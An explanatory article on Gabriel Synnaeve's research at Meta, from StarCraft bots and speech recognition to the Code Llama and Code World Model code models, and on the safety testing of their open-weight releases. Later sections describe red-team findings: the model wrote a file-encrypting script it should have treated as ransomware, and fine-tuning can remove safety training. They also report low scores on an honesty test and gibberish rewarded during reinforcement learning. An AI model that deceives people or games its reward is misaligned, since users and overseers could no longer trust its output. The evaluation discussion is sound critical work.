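# Gabriel Synnaeve's work on code models and their cybersecurity risks at Meta

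## Synnaeve's career and research before code models

Gabriel Synnaeve is a French computer scientist at FAIR, the Meta laboratory founded as Facebook AI Research. Synnaeve first worked on speech recognition and on programs that play the strategy game StarCraft, and later helped to build Meta's code models. These are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that predict the next piece of a text, trained further to write program code. Meta published the weights of several of them, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. People disagree about whether that is wise, because it gives programmers and researchers a tool they can inspect and adapt, but also gives it to people who want help with malicious software, and Meta can no longer cut them off. Synnaeve co-authored the papers introducing the models Code Llama (2023) and Code World Model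 (2025), as well as the paper on CyberSecEval (2023), Meta's first benchmark of the security risks of such models.

### Education and posts

In 2009, according to Facebook AI, Synnaeve was at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, working on inductive logic programming for systems biology. In this method, a program searches for logical rules that, combined with existing biological knowledge, would explain a set of observations. Synnaeve then completed a doctorate at the University of Grenoble in 2012, under Pierre Bessière, on Bayesian models for real-time strategy games. On a homepage from those years, Synnaeve called multiplayer games a convenient middle ground between simulators and the real world, because they have human opponents but a finite world and no faulty sensors.

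On the same homepage, Synnaeve refused to review any longer for conferences or journals that kept their papers behind a paywall, and wrote: "Science has to be spread, read, evaluated, replicated, or it is not science." This statement was about papers and came more than ten years before Code Llama, so it is weak evidence of Synnaeve's views on open weights.

After Grenoble, Synnaeve was a postdoctoral researcher at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, in the team of the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux. The project was to reverse-engineer how babies acquire language, which meant writing programs that find the sounds and words of a language in speech with very little labelling. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists one paper from this work, by Synnaeve and Dupoux, at the ICLR conference in 2015.

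Synnaeve joined FAIR that year, at first as a postdoc. Facebook AI's staff page gives the later title of research scientist but no date. The latest dated record of Synnaeve at FAIR is *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026), which lists Synnaeve as a co-author affiliated with "FAIR at Meta" but gives no job title. Synnaeve also appears to have had a supervising role. In October 2024 Synnaeve advertised on X for an intern to join "my team" at FAIR in Paris, and Fabian Gloeckle, a co-author of Code Llama, names Synnaeve as one of two doctoral advisers.

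Synnaeve's own share of the joint work is harder to establish. The bibliography site dblp lists Synnaeve last of 25 authors on Code Llama and also last on *CWM*, the 2025 paper on Code World Model by the FAIR CodeGen team. In machine learning, the last author is usually a senior researcher who supervised the project. But Meta AI credits Code Llama's first author, Baptiste Rozière, with starting that project. CyberSecEval lists Synnaeve eighteenth of 21 authors, within a run of thirteen names in alphabetical order, so that position doesn't indicate how much Synnaeve contributed.

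### Why StarCraft is hard for a program

StarCraft: Brood War is a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings, raise armies and try to destroy each other. Both play continuously instead of taking turns. Each sees only the area near their own units, and the "fog of war" hides the rest, so a program has to guess what its opponent is preparing from a few glimpses, some of them minutes old.

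The number of possible moves is also enormous. In *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games*, Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues (2018) count up to 200 units per player, about 45 types of unit and a map of 512 by 512 tiles, and say top human players take about 350 actions a minute. A chess program can look ahead by trying legal moves and the replies to them, but 200 units that can each go anywhere at any moment create far too many sequences of moves to search this way.

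The program also receives the result only at the end of the game. At 24 frames a second, a game of 10 to 20 minutes has 14,400 to 28,800 frames. A loss may be due to having too many or too few workers in the third minute, or to a battle in the ninth. *TorchCraft* (Synnaeve, Nardelli and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with the tasks on which deep learning had recently succeeded, such as the classic Atari games. Most of those tasks had a fully visible state, a quick reward and a small set of actions.

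### From a Bayesian bot to the "defogger"

Synnaeve's doctoral work met the hidden information with probability. In Bayesian programming, the programmer writes down which quantities matter and how they depend on one another, and the program learns the actual probabilities from recordings of human games. Bayes' rule then turns a sighting into a guess about the opponent's plan:

$$P(\text{plan} \mid \text{sighting}) \propto P(\text{sighting} \mid \text{plan}) \times P(\text{plan})$$

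In an invented example, one opponent in ten opens with an early air attack. A scout sees a certain building by the fourth minute in 80% of those games and in 5% of the others. Seeing it raises the probability of an air attack from 10% to 64%.

In papers from 2011 and 2012, Synnaeve and Bessière applied this kind of reasoning to the opponent's opening, longer plans, where to attack, and the movements of individual units, which they treated as small robots. The practical motivation, according to Synnaeve's homepage, was that computer opponents at the time were too predictable and too easy to beat. Synnaeve's bot came fourth in the 2012 StarCraft competition at AIIDE, a conference on artificial intelligence in games.

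At FAIR, the aim was for neural networks to learn the structure that Synnaeve had earlier written down by hand. This required a way to connect them to a commercial game from 1998, which TorchCraft provides. Code inside the running game sends the state of play to the learning program, waits, and carries out the commands that come back. The state arrives as a table instead of a picture, with each unit's type, position, hit points, weapon range and the number of frames before it can fire again. The library has two modes. One makes it easy to run many learners side by side but needs a new connection after every match. The other stays connected between matches but allows only one learner per operating system.

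The first experiments with it concerned unit control in battles, and Nicolas Usunier, Synnaeve and two colleagues presented them at ICLR in 2017. They focused on exploration, the need for a learning program to try actions whose value it does not yet know. Programs usually explore by taking a random action now and then, but in a battle this teaches them very little, because the effect of one unit's move is hard to separate from the rest of the fight. The team instead shifted some of the controller network's parameters in a random direction at the start of a battle, kept them fixed until it ended, and then moved the network towards the shifts that had gone well. This produced workable tactics for armies of up to 15 units, where two standard methods struggled.

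In 2018, Synnaeve returned to the fog of war with the "defogger", a model that estimates what the opponent has and where, both at present and up to 30 seconds ahead. He and Zeming Lin were joint first authors of the paper. Synnaeve and colleagues divided the map into a coarse grid and gave the network the number of units of each type that the player could see in each cell, along with the terrain and both players' factions. One part of the network detects spatial patterns, and another retains information over time, since a building that a scout saw four minutes ago still matters. The network predicts which types of building the opponent owns anywhere on the map and how many units of each type are in each cell.

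The team had 65,000 recorded human games for training. Each recording contains both one player's partial view and the true state of the whole map, so the correct answer is available during training, though never during a match. The team left out the first three minutes of each game, when players tend to follow fixed openings without meeting, and everything after the eleventh minute.

The networks were compared with rules of the kind that competition bots used. The simplest rule records where each hidden unit was last seen. A stronger one keeps a record of everything seen so far and adds what the game's rules imply, for instance that a certain unit requires a certain building. The stronger rule was hard to beat at predicting buildings. Most of the networks had higher recall (the share of the real buildings that they found) but lower precision (the share of their predicted buildings that were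 real). The networks gained most on units, which move and can't be deduced as easily by rule.

The team then gave the predictions to a strong rule-based bot, and its win rate against several good community bots went up. This is evidence that learned predictions can help a hand-written bot, though the network did not play the game itself. FAIR also entered its own full-game bot, CherryPi, in the AIIDE competition, where it finished sixth in 2017 and second in 2018.

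### Speech recognition

Alongside his work on games, Synnaeve worked on speech recognition, often with Ronan Collobert. In a conventional recogniser of the time, one part matched short slices of audio to speech sounds, a pronunciation dictionary combined these into words, and a third part chose the most likely sequence of words. Wav2letter, which Collobert, Christian Puhrsch and Synnaeve published in 2016, used a single network to turn audio into letters. It learned from recordings and transcripts without anyone marking where each sound began. Later papers removed more of the hand-made parts, some by replacing the fixed formulas that prepare the sound for the network with filters learned from the raw waveform. In 2019 Tatiana Likhomanenko, Synnaeve and Collobert showed that a letter-based language model could match a word-based one, even without a fixed list of permitted words, which helps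 with names and other words missing from such a list. A live transcription system, which Facebook AI dates to January 2020, handled almost three times as much speech as a well-tuned conventional one, with less delay and fewer wrong words.

The group released much of this work for free. In December 2020 Synnaeve announced 50,000 hours of read speech in eight languages, with trained models, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the recordings if they credit the source. Flashlight, a software library for building neural networks, reached version 0.3 in April 2021. The group was therefore already in the habit of releasing data, code and trained models together before Synnaeve had a code model to release, though there was less reason to worry about who would download speech recognition models.

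### Language models and code models

By 2021 Synnaeve was also working on code. He, Rozière and others wrote a paper on translating programs from one programming language to another, which appeared at ICLR in 2022. The team generated tests automatically, ran the translations against them, and kept only those that passed for training. Nearly all the later experiments also involve running code to find out whether it works.

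A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of a word; in code it may be a bracket or a piece of a variable's name. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. During training, developers feed it very large amounts of text and adjust its weights to make the actual next token more probable. A code model is a language model trained mostly on program code or specialised for writing it.

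Training first produces a base model, which only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an instruct model by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. These examples pair requests with good replies, including refusals of some requests. If the weights are open, anyone else can fine-tune the model too. A user can train an instruct model further until it refuses less, even if the licence forbids this, because nothing in the file prevents it.

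Reinforcement learning trains a system using scores instead of example answers. Each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In StarCraft, the score can be the outcome of the game. For code, Chambon and colleagues describe a standard setup in which the model writes a program, the trainers run it against hidden tests, and the model earns a reward if the program passes.

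The results of this training depend on what the score measures. Chambon and colleagues wanted programs that were fast as well as correct, and first added running time to the reward. The share of solutions that were correct and as fast as the quickest 30% of human solutions rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Part of the problem was that the original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so a random delay of a few hundredths of a second could decide which program looked faster. The team wrote larger tests, timed them on separate machines and designed rewards that gave no credit for fast but wrong answers. Code World Model then reached 30.9% on the same measure, compared with 13.7% after training for correctness alone.

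The usual yardstick for code models is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. To make the figure depend less on luck, researchers generate a larger number *n* of attempts per task, count the *m* correct ones, and work out the chance that a random draw of *k* would include at least one of them. They then average over all tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over tasks of } \left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)$$

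The fraction is the probability of drawing only failures. If two of ten attempts are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78% for the same model on the same task, so two scores are comparable only if *k* is the same. A high pass@5 is also of limited use to a programmer who has no tests to identify a correct attempt. A program counts as correct here if it gives the right outputs on the tests, even if it has a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

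## Training experiments: from Code Llama to Code World Model

### From Llama 2 to Code Llama

Meta released Code Llama in August 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters (weights), and trained a 70-billion version some months later. All of them started from Llama 2, Meta's general language model, which Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens of text, only 80 billion of them code. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Code Llama*, continued its training on another 500 billion tokens, or 1 trillion for the 70B model. Of these tokens, 85% were code, 8% were text about code, such as questions and answers containing snippets, and 7% were ordinary prose, included to preserve the model's ability to handle natural language.

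To test whether starting from the general-purpose Llama 2 helped, the team also trained a 7B model from scratch on the same data mix. At the end of its training, this model predicted code only as well as Code Llama 7B had about halfway through. The comparison leaves out the compute that Llama 2 required, but Meta had already trained that model.

Two additions made the models more useful in a code editor. The first was infilling. Programmers often want to add a line in the middle of a file, but language models write from left to right. The team therefore cut training files at two random places and moved the middle piece to the end, with markers to show where each piece began. The model still predicted one token at a time, but it saw the code on both sides of the gap before filling it. Training this way lowered benchmark scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points for the 7B model and 1.1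 points for the 13B model across two benchmarks. The team trained the 34B model without infilling, but included it in the 70B model because so many users had asked for it.

The second addition was a longer context, the amount of text that the model can take into account at once. Llama 2 handled 4,096 tokens, too few for many source files, let alone a whole project. It keeps track of word order by rotating pairs of numbers inside the network, by an angle that depends on the token's position *n*:

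$$\text{angle} = n \cdot \theta^{-2i/d}$$

Here *i* is the number of the pair and *d* is the length of the list of numbers. Rozière and colleagues raised θ from 10,000 to 1,000,000, which slows the rotation, and trained the models for a while on sequences of 16,384 tokens. The models then remained stable on inputs of up to 100,000 tokens, but they were less good at finding information in those inputs. When the team hid one small function in a long file and asked the models for its return value, accuracy fell once the file exceeded 16,000 tokens. Scores on short problems also dropped slightly.

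There were three variants. The base model, Code Llama, continues or fills in code. Code Llama - Python had 100 billion more tokens of training, three quarters of them Python. Code Llama - Instruct follows requests. The team tested all three on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with tests, and these are the pass@1 scores in per cent:

| Model | 7B | 13B | 34B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12.2 | 20.1 | 22.6 | 30.5 |
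| Code Llama | 33.5 | 36.0 | 48.8 | 53.0 |
| Code Llama - Python | 38.4 | 43.3 | 53.7 | 57.3 |
| Code Llama - Instruct | 34.8 | 42.7 | 41.5 | 67.8 |

The 7B Python model scored 38.4%, ahead of the 70B Llama 2 at 30.5%. Rozière and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 48.1% and GPT-4 at 67.0%. These scores are now of historical interest, and even in 2023 they were a poor guide to performance on hard problems. The 34B base model solved 2.9% of the competition-level problems in APPS, another benchmark, within five attempts.

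### Training on solutions that passed tests

Hiring professional programmers to write the examples that an instruct model needs is expensive. The team reused the instruction data from Llama 2, which contained few coding tasks, and used its own models to generate more. Llama 2 70B generated 62,000 questions in the style of a job interview, and about 52,000 remained after the team removed exact duplicates. For each question, Code Llama 7B generated a set of unit tests (small checks that a function returns the right result) and ten Python solutions. The team ran the solutions and kept the first that passed, along with its question and tests. This produced about 14,000 examples, from a little over a quarter of the questions.

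The team chose the 7B model because, for the same amount of compute, many attempts by a small model were more productive than a few by the 34B one. The filter is a low-compute form of execution feedback, which means using the results of running generated code to select training data or reward a model. Its weakness is that the same model wrote the tests and the solutions, so both could contain the same misreading of the question, and a pass shows only that the solution agrees with the tests.

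The training examples still seem to have helped, though unevenly. On MBPP, a second set of short Python tasks, the 13B instruct model was tested with three worked examples in the prompt and scored 49.4% when trained on them and 46.2% when not. Without worked examples in the prompt, the gap was much larger, 40.2% against 20.4%, but part of it came from the model learning to put its answer in the requested format. The 7B model gained one point with worked examples in the prompt and nothing without them.

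### Credit for Code Llama

Rozière and colleagues mark five authors as core contributors: Rozière, Jonas Gehring, Fabian Gloeckle, Sten Sootla and Synnaeve. This is good evidence that Synnaeve had a substantial part in the work, but it doesn't establish that he led the project. Meta AI credits Rozière with starting it, and Rozière also presented the model, with a product manager, Jeff Wang, in Meta's *Code Llama Unlocked* (2023), a session for developers. None of these sources names Synnaeve as leader.

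### Predicting several tokens at once

In ordinary training, a model predicts only the next token at each position. Much of code is easy to predict this way, since a closing bracket or the rest of a variable's name follows from the text just before it. Harder choices, such as which algorithm to use, are rarer. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) tried to make models look further ahead by training them to predict several tokens at once, in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, on which Synnaeve is the last author.

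Most of the network's layers form a shared trunk, which turns the text so far into a list of numbers. On top of it sit *n* output heads, each one layer deep. The first predicts the next token, the second the token after that, and so on. The ordinary loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, and the new one are:

$$L_1 = -\sum_t \log P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

$$L_n = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_{t+i} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

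Each term is zero if the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, and grows as that probability shrinks. Since all the heads use the same trunk's output, training pushes the trunk to keep information that helps predict tokens a few positions ahead. To compare models of equal size, the team removed one layer from the trunk for every head it added.

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models from 300 million to 13 billion parameters on code. Small models trained with multi-token prediction did worse than ordinary models, but the 13B model solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP than its ordinary counterpart. In absolute terms, these gains are several percentage points. For 7B models trained on 200 billion tokens, four prediction heads generally worked best and raised MBPP pass@1 from 30.0% to 33.8%. With 1 trillion tokens, the gain on MBPP shrank to 2.4 points and the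 gain on HumanEval disappeared. On multiple-choice tests in ordinary language, models with four heads did slightly worse than those with one.

The gain in speed is easier to rely on. When the trained model generates text, the extra heads predict the next three tokens, and the first head checks them together and keeps those that match its own predictions. On code, it accepted an average of 2.5 of the three, which made generation three times as fast. Synnaeve announced the models' release on X in June 2024. *LightMTP* (2026) proposes a lighter version of the method.

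### Learning from failed tests

The language models of 2024 were surprisingly bad at using test results to fix their code. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o three tries at problems from programming competitions. It did slightly better with three independent attempts (25.3%) than when it saw the test results after each one (24.3%). Llama 3.1 8B also did better without the feedback. Synnaeve is the last author of this paper and, with Gehring, one of its two contacts.

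RLEF stands for reinforcement learning with execution feedback. The model reads a problem and writes a program, which the trainers run on a few public tests. If the program fails, they add the error messages and wrong outputs to the conversation, and the model tries again, up to three times in all. Once a program passes the public tests, or the attempts run out, the trainers run it on private tests as well. The model never sees those, because it could otherwise copy the expected outputs into its next answer. For each response *a* to the conversation so far, *c*, the reward is:

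$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid c)}{\rho(a \mid c)}$$

The main part, *r*, is 1 if the final program passes every test, −1 if it fails any, and −0.2 for a response that contains no valid code. The second part compares the probability of the response under the model in training, π, with its probability under the original model, ρ. This discourages the model from drifting too far from the original, and β sets how strongly.

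On the 165 test problems of CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, training raised the share of problems solved by the 70B Llama 3.1 from 27.5% to 40.1% with up to three attempts. The 8B model went from 10.5% to 16.0%. The best earlier system in the comparison, AlphaCodium with GPT-4, had reached 29% by drawing 100 samples and submitting five.

Gehring and colleagues tested whether the model's higher score came from using the feedback, since it might instead have become better at competition problems or learned to vary its attempts. First, they gave the trained 70B model three independent attempts without feedback, and it scored 30.3%, about ten points below its score with feedback. Then they replaced the true test results with those of a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The models repaired far fewer of their mistakes, so they had learned to use the results. But the advantage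 of RLEF is smaller when computing is plentiful. With 100 samples and ten submissions, it raised the 70B model's score only from 50.3% to 54.5%.

### What Code World Model learns from

In RLEF, the model learns what its code does only at the end, from tests. Code World Model, a 32B model from September 2025, received this kind of information much earlier. A world model, in this sense, predicts how an action changes the state of a running program or of a computer with a code project on it. *CWM* lists Synnaeve as one of three "senior core contributors", with Taco Cohen and Yossi Adi.

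The team first trained the model on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code. It then added 5 trillion more in a stage that it calls mid-training, with 30% of the material specific to world modelling. One large part of this consisted of execution traces, line-by-line records of how a running program changes its variables. The team collected more than 120 million Python functions, generated inputs for them, ran them and recorded the local variables before every line. Take this function, modelled on one of the paper's examples:

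```python
def grow(start, rounds):
    total = start
    for k in range(rounds):
        total += total * k
    return total
```

For the call `grow(1, 3)`, the trace runs as follows. As in the team's format, it leaves out values that have not changed.

| New or changed values | Next line to run |
|---|---|
| start = 1, rounds = 3 | `total = start` |
| total = 1 | `for k in range(rounds)` |
| k = 0 | `total += total * k` |
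| none | `for k in range(rounds)` |
| k = 1 | `total += total * k` |
| total = 2 | `for k in range(rounds)` |
| k = 2 | `total += total * k` |
| total = 6 | `for k in range(rounds)` |
| none | `return total` |

The first pass through the loop adds 1 × 0, which leaves the value at 1. The second adds 1 × 1, which makes it 2, and the third adds 2 × 2, so the function returns 6. During training, the model sees the function and has to predict both columns. It can't do this just from how the code looks, although that could be enough to guess a likely next line.

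The other large part came from software agents, language models that work on a project by running commands and editing files. The team prepared thousands of code projects with runnable tests. In some, it planted a bug, such as two swapped variables or a deleted return statement, and checked that a test now failed. In others, it restored the code from just before a real bug fix. Agents running on Llama 3 and Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, then tried to repair the code. This produced 3 million trajectories, which record each command and the computer's reply. The team kept the failed attempts too, because they also show how the computer responds to commands.

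After fine-tuning, the team trained the model with reinforcement learning on competition problems, mathematics and real software bugs. The model had up to 128 turns to fix a bug. It earned a reward of 1 if its fix passed the hidden tests, 0 if the fix failed but closely resembled the human one, and −1 otherwise. Some successful attempts contained stretches of gibberish, which the reward then reinforced, so the team had to detect and reject those attempts. To save time, some machines kept generating attempts while others updated the model and sent out new weights after every four updates. The day after the paper's date, Synnaeve gave similar advice on X: "update the policy often, focus on throughput" (the policy is the model in training).

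### What Code World Model achieved

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and requests from software projects, and uses hidden tests to check whether a fix works. Code World Model solved 53.9% with one attempt each. It reached 65.8% when it wrote 16 candidate fixes and 40 new tests for each problem, and the team used the tests to choose one fix to submit. The 53.9% score also depended on the model using the tools it had trained with. It solved between 36.0% and 42.6% in two agent programs from other developers, and 42.1% with only a command line in the team's own program. Coding agents have since scored much higher, and Meta launched its own, Muse Code, in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta takes on Anthropic and OpenAI with its first AI coding agent* (2026).

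None of this shows how much the traces contributed. For that, the team trained 8B models on different mixes of data, without the reinforcement learning. It measured output prediction on CruxEval, a benchmark that Synnaeve had co-written, in which a model gets a short function and an input and must give the result. Both columns are in per cent:

| Data in mid-training | Output prediction | SWE-bench Verified |
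|---|---|---|
| None of the three special kinds | 45.4 | 14.6 |
| Records of code changes from GitHub | 44.6 | 18.6 |
| The same, plus execution traces | 73.9 | 18.4 |
| The same, plus agent trajectories | 74.5 | 22.1 |

Training on the traces made the model far better at predicting what code returns, but no better at fixing bugs. The difference between 18.6% and 18.4% is a single problem out of 500. Adding the agent data let the model solve about 18 more problems. However, the team tested the agent data only on top of the traces, so the traces may have contributed to that improvement. The experiment still counts against the simplest version of the idea behind the model, that practice in following a program's variables is enough by itself to make a model better at programming.

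Even for predicting outputs, traces were not always the best method. The finished 32B model got 87.7% right on CruxEval when it wrote out a full trace, and 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language. A trace goes wrong when one line contains a complicated expression, since the format doesn't let the model evaluate it in steps. But traces were shorter, averaging 497 tokens compared with 1,164 for ordinary-language reasoning.

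## Safety tests and public statements at the open releases

### Meta's argument and Synnaeve's posts

When Meta released Code Llama on 24 August 2023, it also argued for giving the weights away. In *Introducing Code Llama, a state-of-the-art large language model for coding* (2023), Meta said that code models in particular benefit from openness "both in terms of innovation and safety". It argued that people could build new technology on a model they can download, and that openness would help safety because a whole community could test the model, find its problems and fix them.

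The safety argument resembles the usual one for open-source software, that outsiders may spot bugs the developers missed. Most users of a program want the repaired version, but someone who downloaded Code Llama to write malicious software would have no reason to switch to a safer model. Outside testing can improve later models and the products of well-meaning developers, but it does much less to prevent deliberate misuse. Meta also left part of the testing to those developers and advised them to run their own safety studies on requests for malware and viruses.

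Synnaeve isn't known to have discussed any of this publicly. On the day of the release, Synnaeve posted on X about infilling and long inputs, and added, "Looking forward to what the community will build with it!" In September 2025 Synnaeve introduced Code World Model (CWM) as a model for research, likened it to a debugger inside a neural network, and asked what kind of research it would make possible. Meta announced the 70B Code Llama in January 2024 in an update to its original post, which doesn't mention Synnaeve. Amazon Web Services lists Synnaeve as an author of a product announcement that its customers could run Code Llama.

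Synnaeve does not seem to have discussed the cyber risks of releasing code models in any public interview, talk or post. Synnaeve co-authored two papers that discuss these risks, on Code Llama and CyberSecEval, but both are joint work, so neither can be read as a personal statement. Colleagues gave the known talks. Rozière presented Code Llama to developers, and Jacob Kahn of FAIR presented the later model to software engineers in the talk *Code World Model* (2025).

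### Red teaming Code Llama

The Code Llama team tested its models with standard safety benchmarks and with red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. One benchmark, ToxiGen, uses sentences about 13 minority groups, and a classifier judges whether the model's output is toxic. At 34B, the base model's output was toxic in 17.62% of cases and the instruct model's in 0.00%. The instruct model's training data included examples collected for Llama 2, some of which paired hostile requests with safe answers, and the 34B Llama 2 Chat already scored 0.02%. The improvement on a truthfulness test was smaller, from 34.64% for the base model to 47.37% for the instruct model, while Llama 2 Chat scored 67.20%. Neither benchmark involves writing code, so neither is much help in judging whether the model would assist an attacker.

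The red teaming addressed that question more directly. In three exercises, 25 Meta employees tried to get harmful answers from the instruct model. Some were specialists in malware or in offensive security, the practice of attacking systems to find their weaknesses. The testers paid special attention to dual-intent prompts, requests for code that could serve a harmless or a malicious purpose. The model refused to write ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. But it complied with a request for a script to encrypt every file in the user's home directory.

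This is hard to fix by training the model to refuse more. The same script can protect a person's own files or lock someone else's, depending on whose computer it runs on and who holds the key, and the model is given only the request. Refusing every such request would also make it a poor tool for programmers, and the red teamers already found a few needless refusals. The model could refuse to answer "Can you tell me how to kill a process?", an ordinary question about stopping a program, but answer "How do I kill a process?" Longer safety training also tended to make the models worse at coding.

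Some of the malware and security experts doubted that this mattered much. One said that producing source code "isn't the actual gap" for attackers, although a model might help unskilled ones improve a harmful script over several tries. Another said that malicious programs were already easy to find on public websites and hacking forums. This expert thought that advanced malware was beyond the language models of the time, and that security tools would easily catch the code they did produce.

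These are informed opinions, but Rozière and colleagues don't say how often the red teamers succeeded. The first expert's exception is important because unskilled attackers are the ones who need the help. CyberSecEval, released four months later, was an attempt to measure such help systematically.

The exercises covered only the instruct model. Meta also released the weights of the base and Python models, which were not trained to refuse requests. A user can write the opening lines of a malicious program and have either model continue it.

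### Was Code Llama safer than ChatGPT?

To measure the risk of malicious code, the team gave Code Llama - Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, the prompts that red teamers had written to obtain such code. Some prompts stated a harmful aim openly and others disguised it slightly. The team scored the answers with Llama 2's 70B safety reward model, a network trained on human judgements to predict how safe people would rate an answer. Code Llama's answers tended to score as safer, and Rozière and colleagues concluded that its instruct models were safer than ChatGPT. Meta repeated the finding in its announcement.

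The weakness of this comparison is that the scoring model was related to one of the models it scored. Code Llama - Instruct was trained partly on millions of examples made for Llama 2. The developers had made these by generating several answers to each request and using a reward model to pick one. Code Llama had therefore been trained on the kind of answer that a Llama 2 reward model was likely to prefer. Another company trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it could have given equally safe answers in different words and still scored lower.

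Rozière and colleagues recognised this kind of problem when they used Llama 2's reward model to compare the models' helpfulness, and they warned readers to take the result "with a grain of salt". They gave no such warning about the safety comparison in the same paper. Code Llama may have been safer, but showing this would have required independent human raters or a check of whether the code worked as an attack.

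### What Meta tested before releasing Code World Model

By the time of CWM, Meta had a written procedure for such decisions, the Frontier AI Framework. It lists catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them, and Meta uses it to assess how far a model would contribute. Meta said it expected to update the first version. Two of the scenarios concerned cybersecurity. In the first, an AI system breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. In the second, it finds and reliably exploits unknown, critical flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can repair them.

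A preparedness assessment is Meta's pre-release test of whether a model adds to these risks. Song, Ney and colleagues (2025) published the assessment for CWM, *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, on the day of the release. A later copy (2026) is dated 11 May 2026. The assessment was internal to Meta, as the title page credits the company's preparedness and AI security teams, though Kahn, who presented the model, is one of the contributors. Synnaeve isn't among the 24 authors, so the assessment's judgements can't be attributed to him.

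The team compared CWM with three models that anyone could already download: Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity (% correct) | 63.6 | 70.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| Cybench challenges solved, out of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Hack The Box machines taken over, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
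| Hack The Box steps completed (average %) | 41.0 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 41.9 |
| Exploitation tasks solved, out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Normalised honesty, final answers (%) | 44.8 | 49.8 | 48.4 | 87.3 |

Cybench consists of challenges from past hacking competitions, in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system or cracking a code. On Hack The Box, a training site with whole machines to break into, the models received details of the machine, the kinds of flaw it contained and a list of steps. Whenever they failed a step, they received its result and moved on to the next. Meta wrote the exploitation tasks itself. In most of them, the model had to use a flaw in a compiled program to run its own code on another computer.

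In all three sets, each model could use a command line and Python, and had ten 15-minute attempts per challenge. The team reported pass@10, reasoning that real attackers can also try repeatedly.

Song and colleagues concluded that CWM was comparable to the other models or weaker, and rated its cyber risk "moderate". The figures support "comparable" better than "weaker", because CWM trailed the best model by only one challenge on Cybench and one task in the exploitation set. gpt-oss-120b's score may also be too low, since the model sometimes gave general advice on a challenge instead of attempting it.

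The team also tested knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons, with broadly similar results. It also ran MASK, an honesty test with 1,000 scenarios that pressure a model to contradict what it otherwise states as true. The normalised score counts refusals and evasions as honest, and covers only the cases in which the testers could establish what the model states as true without that pressure. CWM scored 44.8% on its final answers, the lowest of the four models, and 55.5% when the judge could also see its reasoning, which often included what the answer left out. A prompt telling it to think through conflicts between truth and instructions raised the final-answer score by about 12 points, but the team didn't check whether the prompt made the model worse at other tasks.

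Song and colleagues described CWM's honesty as similar to that of most open models but far below that of gpt-oss-120b. They also tested for power-seeking and resistance to correction. They reported nothing concerning but withheld the results because they considered the research too immature to interpret.

### Does a model no stronger than existing ones add risk?

Meta's decision to release CWM rests largely on comparing it with models that are already available. Someone who wants help with an attack can already download Qwen3-Coder or gpt-oss-120b. If CWM is no better at attacking, it gives that person nothing new. The tests don't have to measure danger accurately to support this reasoning, because the ranking could still be right if the simple tools held all four models back about equally.

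However, comparing CWM with other models can make a high score look harmless. On a test of practical virology problems, CWM scored 23.8% and human experts scored 22.0%. That result would warrant a closer look on its own, but gpt-oss-120b had scored 40.7%, so by Meta's reasoning CWM added no risk.

The baseline also moves with each release. If a developer publishes a model that solves 20 of the 40 Cybench challenges, other developers can use the same argument to publish models that solve 20, even if they would previously have stopped at 10, so the least cautious developer sets the limit for all of them. Small test sets make this worse, because a model that solves one or two more challenges than its rivals can pass as their equal and then become part of the baseline for the next release.

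The two cyber scenarios in Meta's framework set a firmer standard than comparison with other models, because they describe fixed levels of ability. CWM failed to take over any of ten practice machines, even when it was given the steps. This is better evidence than its rank among four models that it was far from being able to break into a corporate network by itself. If anyone published the weights of a model that could do that, the comparison alone would give no reason to withhold the next model with the same ability.

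The assessment also left out malicious fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals or make it better at causing harm. Song and colleagues assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That is a poor assumption for open weights, because a single expert can retrain the model and post the result for anyone to download. The team cited Dmitrii Volkov's 2024 paper, whose title refers to removing Llama 3's safety training "in minutes", and said it intended to explore fine-tuning in future assessments.

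In Meta's defence, people can retrain the other three models too, so the omission changes the conclusion only if CWM gains more from retraining than they do. It might, because Meta had trained CWM on long sequences of computer commands, and with 32 billion parameters it needs much less memory than Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion. Meta also published versions from two earlier stages of training, which give people retraining the model more starting points. Without a test, nobody can know how much difference this makes.

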